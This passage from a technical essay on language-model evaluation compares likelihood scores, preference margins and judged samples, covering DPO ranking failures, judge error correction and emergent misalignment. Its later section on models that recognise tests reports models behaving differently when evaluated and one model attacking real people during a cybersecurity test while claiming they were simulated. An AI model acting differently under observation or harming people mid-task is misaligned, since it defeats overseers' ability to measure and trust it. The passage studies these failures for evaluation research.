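A fall in likelihood matters more for a short answer than for a long one. When the probability of a one-word reply drops from 0.85 to 0.01, the model must be giving other replies 84 percentage points more often, though the drop doesn't show which ones. A 300-token answer with a loss of 240 nats had a probability of e^−240, so the model would almost never have written it word for word, and a further fall of 30 nats frees practically no probability for other answers. That fall matters only if similar answers have also become less likely and worse ones have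 replaced them.

The size of the fall is also a poor measure of harm, because the bad-answer rate has little effect on log-likelihood. If every prompt had the same refusal rate, a drop from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent would by itself lower the log-likelihood of a refusal by ln(0.744 / 0.334), or 0.8 nats. The log-likelihood of a single outlier token in a good answer can fall by more than ten times as much.

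When Vu and colleagues reduced the penalty strength in DPO from 0.1 to 0.01, the log-likelihood of the expert recordings fell by 3.5 nats per token and the word error rate rose to 30 per cent. Unlike a smaller fall, one of that size across a whole test set is a good reason to stop a run and look at the output. The output still needs checking when likelihood is stable or rising, as Llama's results with the added likelihood term show.

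When the likelihood of preferred answers shows an ordinary fall, developers need to find out what the model now writes instead. They can compare its answers to the same prompts before and after tuning, including prompts where the opposite answer would be dangerous. In the refusal experiment, a hundred answers from each version of Llama would have been enough to reveal the problem, since the difference of 41 percentage points is more than six times the standard error for samples of that size.

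## Comparing the likelihood of good and bad answers

Peirce corrected Finley's tornado score by subtracting the false alarms from the hits. The likelihood test allows a similar correction, which is to score a bad answer to each prompt as well as a good one. Preference data already contain such pairs. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, the *margin* is the difference in log-likelihood:

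margin = ln q(c | x) − ln q(d | x)

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive margin. A model that ranks the answers at random gets 50 per cent, which gives a fixed baseline. Perplexity has no such baseline because it depends on the entropy of the writers' answers, which is unknown.

### What a pair cancels and what it leaves

Anything that makes both answers equally improbable cancels out of the margin. If both mention the same unusual name, the 13.8 nats it subtracts from each log-likelihood largely cancel. If they open with the same words, those tokens have identical probabilities and cancel exactly. Much of the effect of style also cancels if the same person or model wrote both answers. If GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and a weaker model wrote the rejected ones, the margin partly measures how much more probable GPT-4's style is under the model being tested.

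The subtraction also makes rare failures easier to detect. In an earlier example, two models refused a dangerous request 99 and 50 per cent of the time, yet had almost the same perplexity on a 100-token refusal. Suppose the only alternative is an equally long answer that complies, and that each model predicts the rest of the two answers equally well after the first token. The margin is then ln(0.99 / 0.01), or 4.6 nats, for the first model and 0 for the second. Reducing the first model's compliance from 1 per cent to 1 in 10,000 would add another 4.6 nats to its margin, but only 0.01 nats to the log-likelihood of the refusal.

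Length doesn't cancel, so choosing between totals and averages can reverse a ranking, as it did for the terse and thorough answers compared earlier.

A more serious problem is that each pair covers only one bad answer. Suppose a model gives a good answer a probability of 0.01 and spreads the other 0.99 evenly over 9,900 wordings of the same bad advice. Each bad wording has a probability of 0.0001, so the model ranks the good answer above each of them. Its pairwise accuracy is 100 per cent, even though it gives bad advice 99 per cent of the time.

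The average margin has no upper limit either, because a model can raise it by making the rejected answers less probable, however improbable they already are.

### Larger models rank more pairs correctly

Li measured pairwise accuracy for eight versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The test used 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a collection for testing reward models, and compared average log-likelihoods per token:

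| Parameters | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| 3 billion | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| 7 billion | 72.6% | 77.1% |

Accuracy rose with model size, and the instruction-tuned version did better than the base model at every size, although the confidence intervals overlap at the two smallest. The models did well on pairs about code but worse on pairs about refusals and safety and on pairs designed to be misleading. The overall figure doesn't show these lower scores, which would matter most to a developer worried about dangerous answers.

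The average margin grew from 0.09 nats per token for the smallest base model to 0.35 for the largest instruction-tuned one. When Li put the prompts into Qwen's own chat format, the latter margin nearly doubled to 0.69, while accuracy rose only from 77.1 to 77.8 per cent. Margins are therefore comparable only between tests that format the prompt the same way.

Pairwise accuracy is easier to estimate. Each pair contributes either 0 or 1, so a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of independent pairs for an error of at most ε with 95 per cent confidence:

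K ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²)

This comes to 738 pairs for an error of 5 percentage points and about 4,600 for an error of 2 points.

Li did not have the models write any answers, and left the comparison with judges to later work. The results are consistent with pairwise accuracy tracking behaviour, but they don't test whether it does. Larger and instruction-tuned models are better at most things, so many measures would rank these eight models in a similar order.

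### Why DPO leaves many rankings wrong

Two years earlier, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had reported low accuracy for models already tuned on preferences. On pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions with human preferences, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT each ranked 40 per cent of pairs correctly by total log-likelihood. Zephyr and Tulu 2, two 7-billion-parameter models tuned with DPO, each ranked 42 per cent correctly. Dividing by length raised all four to 53 or 54 per cent. Accuracy by total log-likelihood was probably below 50 per cent because annotators tend to choose longer answers, which usually have lower totals.

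In theory, preference tuning should do much better. Let a be the share of annotators who prefer c to d. The formula for the distribution that maximises reward with a KL penalty then implies

q(c) / q(d) = s(c) / s(d) × (a / (1 − a))^(1/β)

where s is the model before tuning. If 80 per cent of annotators prefer c and β is 0.1, the last factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. Perfect tuning would therefore correct any wrong ranking in which the rejected answer started less than 13.9 nats ahead. Chen and colleagues estimated that perfectly tuned versions of the four models would typically rank between 93 and 99 per cent of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly by total log-likelihood.

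Real training stops long before that optimum. The DPO loss on a pair depends on how much the gap between the two answers' log-likelihoods has changed since training began. If the rejected answer starts k nats ahead, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss falls below −ln σ(βk). With β = 0.1 and k = 30, that threshold is about 0.05, so the loss can fall from its initial 0.69 almost to 0.05 while the ranking stays wrong. A difference in length can easily produce a 30-nat lead. If both answers average 0.75 nats per token, a chosen answer that is 40 tokens longer starts 30 nats behind.

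In one experiment, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on conversations from Anthropic. When the validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the rankings that were wrong at the start. It had mainly widened the margin between answers in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

The "accuracy" in a DPO training log usually doesn't show whether the chosen answer is more likely than the rejected one, because it measures changes in likelihood since the start of training. Suppose the chosen answer's log-likelihood rises from −240 to −238 and the rejected answer's falls from −200 to −210. The pair counts as correct because the chosen answer has gained 12 nats relative to the rejected one, but the rejected answer is still 28 nats more likely.

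Chen and colleagues also compared pairwise accuracy with the quality of Pythia's answers, measured as a win rate over 500 answers judged by GPT-4. Early in training, accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's parameters moved further from their starting values, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. In a second experiment, they varied how strongly the loss depended on the starting model. Accuracy and win rate were correlated when this dependence was strong. They suggest that widening the margin too far damages the writing ability a model acquires in pretraining. The win rates are limited evidence on their own because they came from one small model answering its training prompts.

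### Nearly perfect ranking and useless text

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found a far more extreme case. They trained Llama 2 7B to rank four responses to a driving situation by how serious the consequences would be, using the average log-likelihood per token as the score. On 600 new lists of responses, the model gave the best response the highest score 99.5 per cent of the time and ordered more than 94 per cent of pairs correctly. But when it wrote its own answers, 96 per cent were degenerate, and nearly all of those just repeated "textt", a token to which the original model had assigned an extremely low probability.

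The failure also occurred in models other than Llama 2. Of 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed, some only after six times as much training. Twelve of the 14 settled on a single token, while the other two, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 2 9B, mostly cycled through forms of the word "collision" or "crash".

The researchers traced the collapse to the hidden embedding, the vector a model uses to score each possible next token. Training had added nearly the same vector to it at every position, in both chosen and rejected answers. This raised the scores of tokens whose own vectors pointed in the same direction. Suppose a junk token starts 20 nats below the most likely token, and the shift raises its score by 40 nats relative to ordinary tokens. The junk token now leads by 20 nats, and every ordinary token has lost about 20 nats of log-probability. Both answers consist of ordinary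 tokens, so both become far less likely, while the margin between them stays about the same.

Measurements on four collapsed models are consistent with this. The shift alone lowered the log-likelihood of both answers by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the average margin by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. This is a severe form of likelihood displacement that neither pairwise accuracy nor the margin reveals.

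The researchers then tested whether the shift was the cause. When they added it to an untouched base model, the junk token dominated the output on every held-out prompt, but random vectors of the same size did not have this effect. When they subtracted half of the shift's effect on token scores from the collapsed Llama model, the share of degenerate answers to 60 prompts fell from 100 per cent to zero. The repaired model wrote normal text again but not in the required answer format, because it had learned to recognise the best answer but not to write one in that format.

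### When accuracy and quality part ways

Not every training method causes this collapse. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how wide the margin must be before a method's training pressure fades. That margin is about 42 nats per token for their ranking method and 2.4 for SimPO, a popular relative of DPO that also averages over tokens. For DPO it is about 0.3, because DPO adds up log-likelihoods over the whole answer.

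To compare accuracy with quality, they trained Llama 2 7B in 17 different ways on UltraFeedback. Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, then compared each version's answers to 300 held-out prompts with those of the base model, which had a pairwise accuracy of 60 per cent. Four of the results were:

| Training method | Pairwise accuracy | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63% | 68% |
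| Per-token ranking | 68% | 25% |
| SimPO | 67% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, three times the training | 76% | 7% |

Across the 17 versions, the rank correlation between accuracy and win rate was −0.78. It was −0.79 with a second reward model, ArmoRM. A developer who picked the version with the highest accuracy would have picked one of the worst at writing answers, and would have dismissed DPO as barely better than no training.

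Most of this correlation comes from a split between two groups. The six versions with an accuracy of 66 per cent or less all won more than half of their comparisons, and the other eleven won at most 26 per cent. Within those eleven, the correlation is only about −0.3. So there is strong evidence that some kinds of training improve ranking while making the text much worse, but weaker evidence that each further gain in accuracy makes the text worse.

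Another measure computed under teacher forcing did better. Some tokens had lost probability since training began, and this measure is the share of that lost probability that went to the base model's ten most likely tokens. It correlated with the two win rates at +0.74 and +0.87. The measure includes tokens that appear in neither answer, which is where the damage occurred.

Most of the runs started from base models, whereas developers normally apply supervised fine-tuning first. The paper's one test of the usual order applied SimPO to a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B released by SimPO's developers. Pairwise accuracy rose from 62 to 67 per cent after three passes through the data and to 75 per cent after nine. The win rate against the fine-tuned model was 63 per cent after three passes but 34 per cent after nine. No junk token came to dominate the output, so ranking can improve while quality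 falls even without a collapse.

The win rates also depend on reward models rather than human readers. Both reward models scored UltraFeedback's chosen answers higher than the base model's on at least 95 per cent of prompts, so they could detect large differences in quality. The findings are reassuring for ordinary DPO because it still won 66 per cent of comparisons after three times the usual training.

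The damage can also be limited to certain tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on preference pairs about company filings, using a length-normalized form of DPO with an added term that protects the likelihood of the chosen answers. The chosen answers gained 14 nats per token on the rejected ones, and more than 96 per cent of this came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. Yuan then tested three tasks, averaging over eight training runs:

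| Task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a filing | −0.6 |
| Writing a structured command for a search tool | −3.5 |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | −30 |

The third task requires the model to reply with only a label. The preference data contained no examples of this task, and most of the chosen answers were long analyses, so the widening margin did not reflect the model's declining ability to give a one-label reply. The margin was also less than half as large when Yuan measured it with uncompressed weights instead of the compressed ones used in training. Yuan also cites a 2026 study by Pollanen, in which the margin had a correlation of −0.91 with performance on logic tasks as the penalty strength varied.

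### Margins in research on emergent misalignment

Researchers also use margins to study *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models trained on insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

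The main measure in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) is a likelihood margin, the log-likelihood of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, so a higher margin is worse. Three misaligned models wrote a total of 96 answers to each prompt. A judge model graded the answers, and Nadaf paired clearly misaligned ones with clearly aligned ones, which gave 195 pairs on 75 prompts. Because the same three models wrote both the aligned and misaligned answers, much of the effect of authorship should cancel. Nadaf let the answers in a pair differ in length by up to 96 tokens because a stricter limit had excluded the most clearly misaligned answers, which tended to be long.

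Nadaf gives three reasons for preferring the margin to judged answers:

1. The judge used only about ten different scores, so the share of answers below the threshold for misalignment depended mostly on how often it gave one particular score.
2. The judged answers did not separate models trained on insecure code from models trained on the educational version.
3. The margin has a gradient, so one can calculate how a single training step would change it.

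The third reason is a real advantage, because a judged rate has no gradient. The second is less convincing, because if two models behave alike, a measure that separates them may be detecting something other than behaviour.

The gradient did distinguish the two kinds of training. On 69 per cent of prompts, the first training step on insecure code pushed the margin further towards the misaligned answer than the first step on the educational version, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push that both had in common. A step on harmless chat data pointed towards misaligned answers even more strongly than a step on insecure code. After full training, the order was, if anything, the reverse of what the gradient suggested. The judge found 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers misaligned in the models trained on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent in those trained on the educational version.

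A further experiment shows how much a margin can rise without bad behaviour. Nadaf trained models on a mixture of bad examples from four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code), and others on a harmless mixture of the same size. The figures work out as follows, with changes in nats per answer:

| | Bad examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-likelihood of misaligned answers | +128 | +115 |
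| Change in log-likelihood of aligned answers | +84 | +77 |
| Change in margin | +44 | +38 |
| Answers judged misaligned | 26.9% | 1.0% |

Both kinds of training made aligned and misaligned answers much more likely. Nadaf could not explain the rise for aligned answers, but one possibility is a shared style, since fine-tuned models wrote all of them. Subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removed most of the shared rise, but this margin still rose by 38 nats in models that almost never misbehaved. Someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that the harmless data were dangerous.

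Nadaf instead used judged answers to support the paper's central claim. Blocking a small set of internal directions during training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, an effect large enough for even a coarse judge to detect.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports both measures for three smaller models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. It also tests what happens when attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, lose the influence of the harmful training. The results were:

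| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in margin after harmful training (nats per token) | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Answers judged misaligned | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Fall in margin after switching off five heads (nats per token) | 0.066 | 0.148 | 0.110 |
| Fall in misaligned answers after restoring five heads (percentage points) | 16.0 | 38.2 | 30.6 |

The financial model had both the largest rise in margin and the most misaligned answers, while the other two were close on both measures. For the changes to the heads, all three models fall in the same order on both measures. This is the best sign in these studies that margins can track generated behaviour, but three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The two tests also used different prompts, and one switched the heads off while the other restored their original behaviour. The paper does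 not report a correlation between the measures.

The absolute size of the margin is harder to interpret than its change. On nine test prompts, the sports model's average margin was −0.022 nats per token, and it wrote misaligned answers 42 per cent of the time. A margin this small does not imply a nearly even split, because over a 200-token answer it adds up to 4.4 nats, or odds of about 80 to 1 in favour of the aligned answer. Those odds don't give the rate of misaligned answers either, because they compare only two exact texts and the model can write misaligned answers in countless other ways.

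Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, use only sampled and judged answers. They trained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets and tested the results on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They also asked the models the eight questions commonly used in this field. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates of misalignment on those questions, 68 per cent differed substantially in at least one of the eight behaviours. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the same questions but had become noticeably more discriminatory.

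The same problem applies to margins, because a set of pairs with no examples of discrimination gives no direct evidence of whether a model discriminates. Nadaf's pairs cover 23 categories of prompt, but about a quarter of them concern medical advice or vulnerable users. Comparing two fluent texts also doesn't measure whether a model's own answers are coherent. When Domingues and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points on average. Only three models have been compared so far to see whether margins predict behaviour. Scoring a fixed set of pairs with Domingues and colleagues' 104 trained models would be a much better test.

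## Sampling answers and judging them

A set of answer pairs can test only for the kinds of bad answer it contains. The main alternative is to have the model write its own answers and report the share that a judge marks as bad. This measures behaviour more directly than likelihood does, but the result depends on the prompts, the number of answers and the accuracy of the judge. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

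### From prompts to a rate

Domingues and colleagues, for example, collected prompts from existing benchmarks and had each of their 104 fine-tuned models write ten answers to every open-ended prompt. They sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Two judge models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, graded each answer from 0 to 100, once for coherence and once for the behaviour being tested. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for behaviour.

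Small decisions in such a protocol can change the rate a lot. The team counted a refusal as a good answer to a dangerous request, but left refusals out when measuring hallucination, because a refusal contains no facts to check. If a model refuses 60 of 100 factual questions and makes something up in 10 of its 40 answers, its hallucination rate is 25 per cent under this rule, but would be 10 per cent if refusals counted as good answers.

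The team scored each answer by averaging all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, rather than having the judge write down a single grade. If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a grade of 20 and 0.4 to a grade of 40, the answer scores 28, just under the threshold. This allows finer distinctions than the ten or so different scores that Nadaf's judge gave.

The sampling settings should match those users get. In the earlier example with two good answers and one bad one, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut model A's bad-answer rate from 10 to 2.4 per cent. At matching settings, the share of bad answers in the sample estimates 1 − q(G), the total probability of all bad answers, without anyone having to list them.

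Sampling also shows what a model does after making a mistake. Suppose two models carry out a ten-step calculation, and each gets the next step wrong 2 per cent of the time when its work so far is correct. The first model corrects a mistake at the next step nine times in ten, while the second always carries it forward. The first model's final result is wrong 2.2 per cent of the time and the second's 18.3 per cent. If both give the correct steps the same probabilities, they score the same on a likelihood test, because teacher forcing has them predict each step from correct earlier steps.

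### How many answers to sample

If a model gives bad answers at a rate r, the chance that n independent answers include no bad one is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95 per cent confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

| Answers sampled, none bad | Upper limit on the rate | Chance of seeing a bad answer if the rate is 1% |
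|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | over 99.9% |

The last row shows what it takes to rule out an assistant that helps someone make a poison once in 100,000 conversations. For more common failures, sampling is far more efficient than likelihood. About 1,200 answers from each model are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, with a difference of twice its standard error. In an earlier example, the likelihood test needed four million reference answers to meet the same standard, and it still could not show that the difference came from bad answers.

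These formulas assume that the answers are independent, and ten answers to one prompt usually are not. In the extreme case, each prompt either always or never leads to a bad answer. A thousand answers to 100 prompts then contain no more information than one answer to each prompt, so a sample with no bad answers gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the rate of bad answers, instead of 0.3 per cent.

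Developers can find rare failures faster by choosing risky prompts. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 asks for a poison and the model helps in a tenth of those, so the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. If developers tested 300 such requests, they would see about 30 bad answers. To calculate the overall rate, they would also need to know how often real users make the request, and the method misses kinds of risky prompts that nobody thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many targeted tests but still cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

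### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

Judges make two kinds of mistake: they pass bad answers and flag good ones. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of bad answers it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good answers it passes. If the true rate of bad answers is t, then

observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Take a true rate of 1 per cent, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are bad, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The observed rate is 288 in 10,000, or 2.9 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. The same judge gives these results at other rates:

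| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 46% |

This judge overstates the rate when the true rate is below 16.7 per cent and understates it when the true rate is higher. If two models have true rates of 0.1 and 1 per cent, a tenfold difference, their measured rates are 2.1 and 2.9 per cent.

Solving the equation for t gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

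t = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1 per cent. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, answers that both people and the judge have graded. Their confidence interval allows for errors in those estimates.

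When failures are rare, the calibration error can be larger than the failure rate. Suppose people have graded 200 answers as good, and the judge wrongly flagged four of them. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, however many answers the judge grades. Reducing that to 0.1 points would take about 25,000 good answers graded by people. Without the judge, people could reach the same precision by grading a random sample of about 10,000 answers. The judge reduces the human grading needed when bad answers are common. If 30 per cent of answers are bad and the calibration set has equal numbers of good and bad answers, the correction needs less than a quarter as many human grades as a random sample graded only by people.

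When failures are rare, another option is for people to read every answer that the judge flags. In the example, they would read 288 answers instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 bad ones. This underestimates the failure rate because nobody checks the answers that the judge passed. For this reason, UK AISI treated its figures for models' attempts to cheat in its tests as lower bounds, even though it had refined its monitor several times.

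The correction can also produce impossible negative rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model that labelled pairs of points from different reviewers as similar or dissimilar. The model had wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2 per cent, so any observed rate of similar pairs below that gave a negative estimate, which the paper set to zero. With only 94 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 9 per cent.

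*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak judge magnifies errors in the corrected rate, because the denominator in the correction becomes small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

The calibration answers also have to be typical of the answers being tested. Developers can safely include extra bad answers, since sensitivity and specificity are estimated separately, but the bad answers mustn't be unusually easy to spot. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore recommends drawing the validation sample in the same way as the main sample. Otherwise, if the judge makes more mistakes on the riskiest material, the correction will use the wrong error rates.

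### Accuracy and bias in practice

Papers often report how frequently a judge agrees with people. In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations that include images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched manually checked safety verdicts on 269 of 300 conversations, or 89.7 per cent. But a judge that called every conversation safe would score about the same if a tenth of them were unsafe.

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) provides the full table for two automated judges, which graded one model's answers to 400 harmful requests:

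| | DeepSeek-based judge: unsafe | DeepSeek-based judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

The judges agreed on 90 per cent of the answers, but a judge that rated every answer safe would have agreed with Llama Guard on 84.5 per cent. Of the 62 answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe, the other judge rated 26 (42 per cent) safe. Neither judge's ratings are ground truth, so the table shows how much the choice of judge matters but not which judge was right.

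Sensitivity can be much lower than this. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model judge recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns in commercial agents that carry out transactions. In one case it reported no defects. If we knew that a judge flagged 20 per cent of bad answers, a sample of 300 with no flags would limit the true rate of bad answers to 5 per cent instead of 1, because the limit becomes 3 / (n × sensitivity). Without human labels the sensitivity is unknown, and the paper stresses that a judged rate of zero then puts no limit on the true rate.

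Judges have even more trouble with material that experts find hard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and were ones the researchers were confident about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice in 60 per cent of pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

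With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models precisely. The reference is also uncertain, because researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and the filtering. Still, a judge this weak would hide most real differences. If one model's answers are better than another's in 80 per cent of comparisons and the judge picks the better answer 60 per cent of the time, the measured win rate will be only 56 per cent.

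A judge's random mistakes pull win rates towards 50 per cent, but its biases can favour the wrong model. For example, whether DPO appeared to improve Im and colleagues' Llama model depended on whether the results were corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Calibrating the judge on one model's answers may not help, because the correction works for another model only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both. Suppose two models each give bad answers 10 per cent of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of each model's good answers. It catches 90 per cent of the first model's bad answers but only 60 per cent of the second's, which are longer and sound more confident. The judge therefore flags 10.8 per cent of the first model's answers and 7.8 per cent of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first model's calibration gives 10 and 6.6 per cent, so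 the second model still looks better.

Information about the author can also affect a verdict. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a user's answer to a multiple-choice question was correct, and varied whether the user claimed to be male or female. Wherever the difference was statistically significant, the models accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong. A judge might similarly favour text it can recognise as coming from its own family of models. Domingues and colleagues guarded against this by choosing judges from two families and averaging the results, which reduces a bias in one judge but not a bias that both share.

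### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect judge can assess only what the model does during the test, and a model that detects that it is being tested may act differently in use. Developers can also monitor models in use, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes automated audits in which Anthropic checked how often Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test affected what it did. An investigator with access to the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge looked for signs that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found such signs in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for reporting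 little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Reading a model's output is not a reliable way to detect this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that in UK AISI's tests an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts in real use, and correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests.

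If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, even 300,000 sampled answers with no bad ones limit the rate of bad answers only on prompts that look like tests. Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

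If a model answers without reasoning first, scoring fixed text is as vulnerable as sampling to the model behaving differently when a prompt looks like a test, because both methods depend on the same probabilities. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99 per cent of the time when the prompt looks like a test and 80 per cent of the time otherwise. On a test-like prompt, sampling finds a refusal rate of 99 per cent, and the total probability of refusing is also 0.99. The two measures are equally misleading, and more realistic prompts would improve both.

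Scoring a reasoning model's likelihoods with an empty chain of thought leaves it no space to reason about whether it is being tested, so test awareness might affect the score less. But the probes on Llama suggest that a model can detect a test from the prompt alone, and a polished reference answer could also be a clue. These studies didn't measure how test awareness changes the likelihood of fixed answers. To find out, researchers could write the same request in two styles, one like a benchmark and one like a real user's message. They could then score the same answers after both prompts, sample new answers to both, and compare how the likelihoods and the sampled answers change.

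### Likelihood and generation on the same models

In experiments that apply both kinds of measure to the same models, likelihood tends to be more precise. Pant and colleagues trained each of their three smaller Nepali models three times. Bits per byte had a standard deviation of at most 0.003 across those runs, so Llama-3.2-3B's lead of 0.042 over Qwen2.5-3B was clear. The overlap score chrF++ differed by up to 1.89 points between runs of the same model, far more than the 0.09-point difference between the two models' averages. Resampling the test questions gave that difference a 95 per cent interval of −0.50 to 0.31, so either model could be ahead.

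The greater precision doesn't show whether users would notice the difference. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B already had the best likelihood of the three models, but it failed in its own ways. With one prompt format it copied part of the prompt in 135 of 1,000 answers, and with another it got stuck repeating lines in 110 of the 794 answers long enough to check. Between 54 and 92 per cent of the untuned models' answers, depending on the model and the format, appeared to be in English instead of Nepali. Readers can see such failures in a page of output, whereas bits per byte shows only that something is wrong.

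Sorokovikova and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,800 multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B that it was, for example, a woman, a refugee or an AI, and checked whether its accuracy changed. For generation, the model wrote the letter of its answer. For likelihood, the software inserted each of the four letters in turn and chose the one that made the text most probable. The scores' standard deviation averaged 2.0 percentage points with generation and 1.3 with likelihood. Hardly any of the differences between personas were significant, so the extra variation with generation was probably noise. But when the answer is one of four letters, the software can score every possible answer, which it can't do for open-ended questions.

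A precise measure can still rank models in the wrong order. In the ECHO experiments, models with higher pairwise accuracy tended to have lower win rates (rank correlation −0.78).

### Combining human ratings with likelihood

Researchers sometimes report perplexity as a measure of variety alongside human ratings of quality. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, object that the two figures may describe different systems. Perplexity describes the model's full distribution, while the ratings often cover answers produced by searching for the most probable text. A model can then appear both varied and good even though no single setting achieves both.

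They propose a single score based on how well an ideal classifier could tell the model's text from human text. Suppose the classifier sees an equal mixture of the two, where p(y) is the probability that people write y and q(y) is the probability that the model does. Its best strategy is to answer "human" whenever p(y) is larger than q(y). Twice its error rate is then

Σ min(p(y), q(y))

The result is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no text in common. An answer that the human writers never give adds nothing to the sum, so if they never give a bad answer, the score can't exceed q(G). A true score of 0.99 would then guarantee a bad-answer rate of at most 1 per cent. The model that produced noise 99 per cent of the time lost only 4.61 nats of log-likelihood, but it would score at most about 0.01 here.

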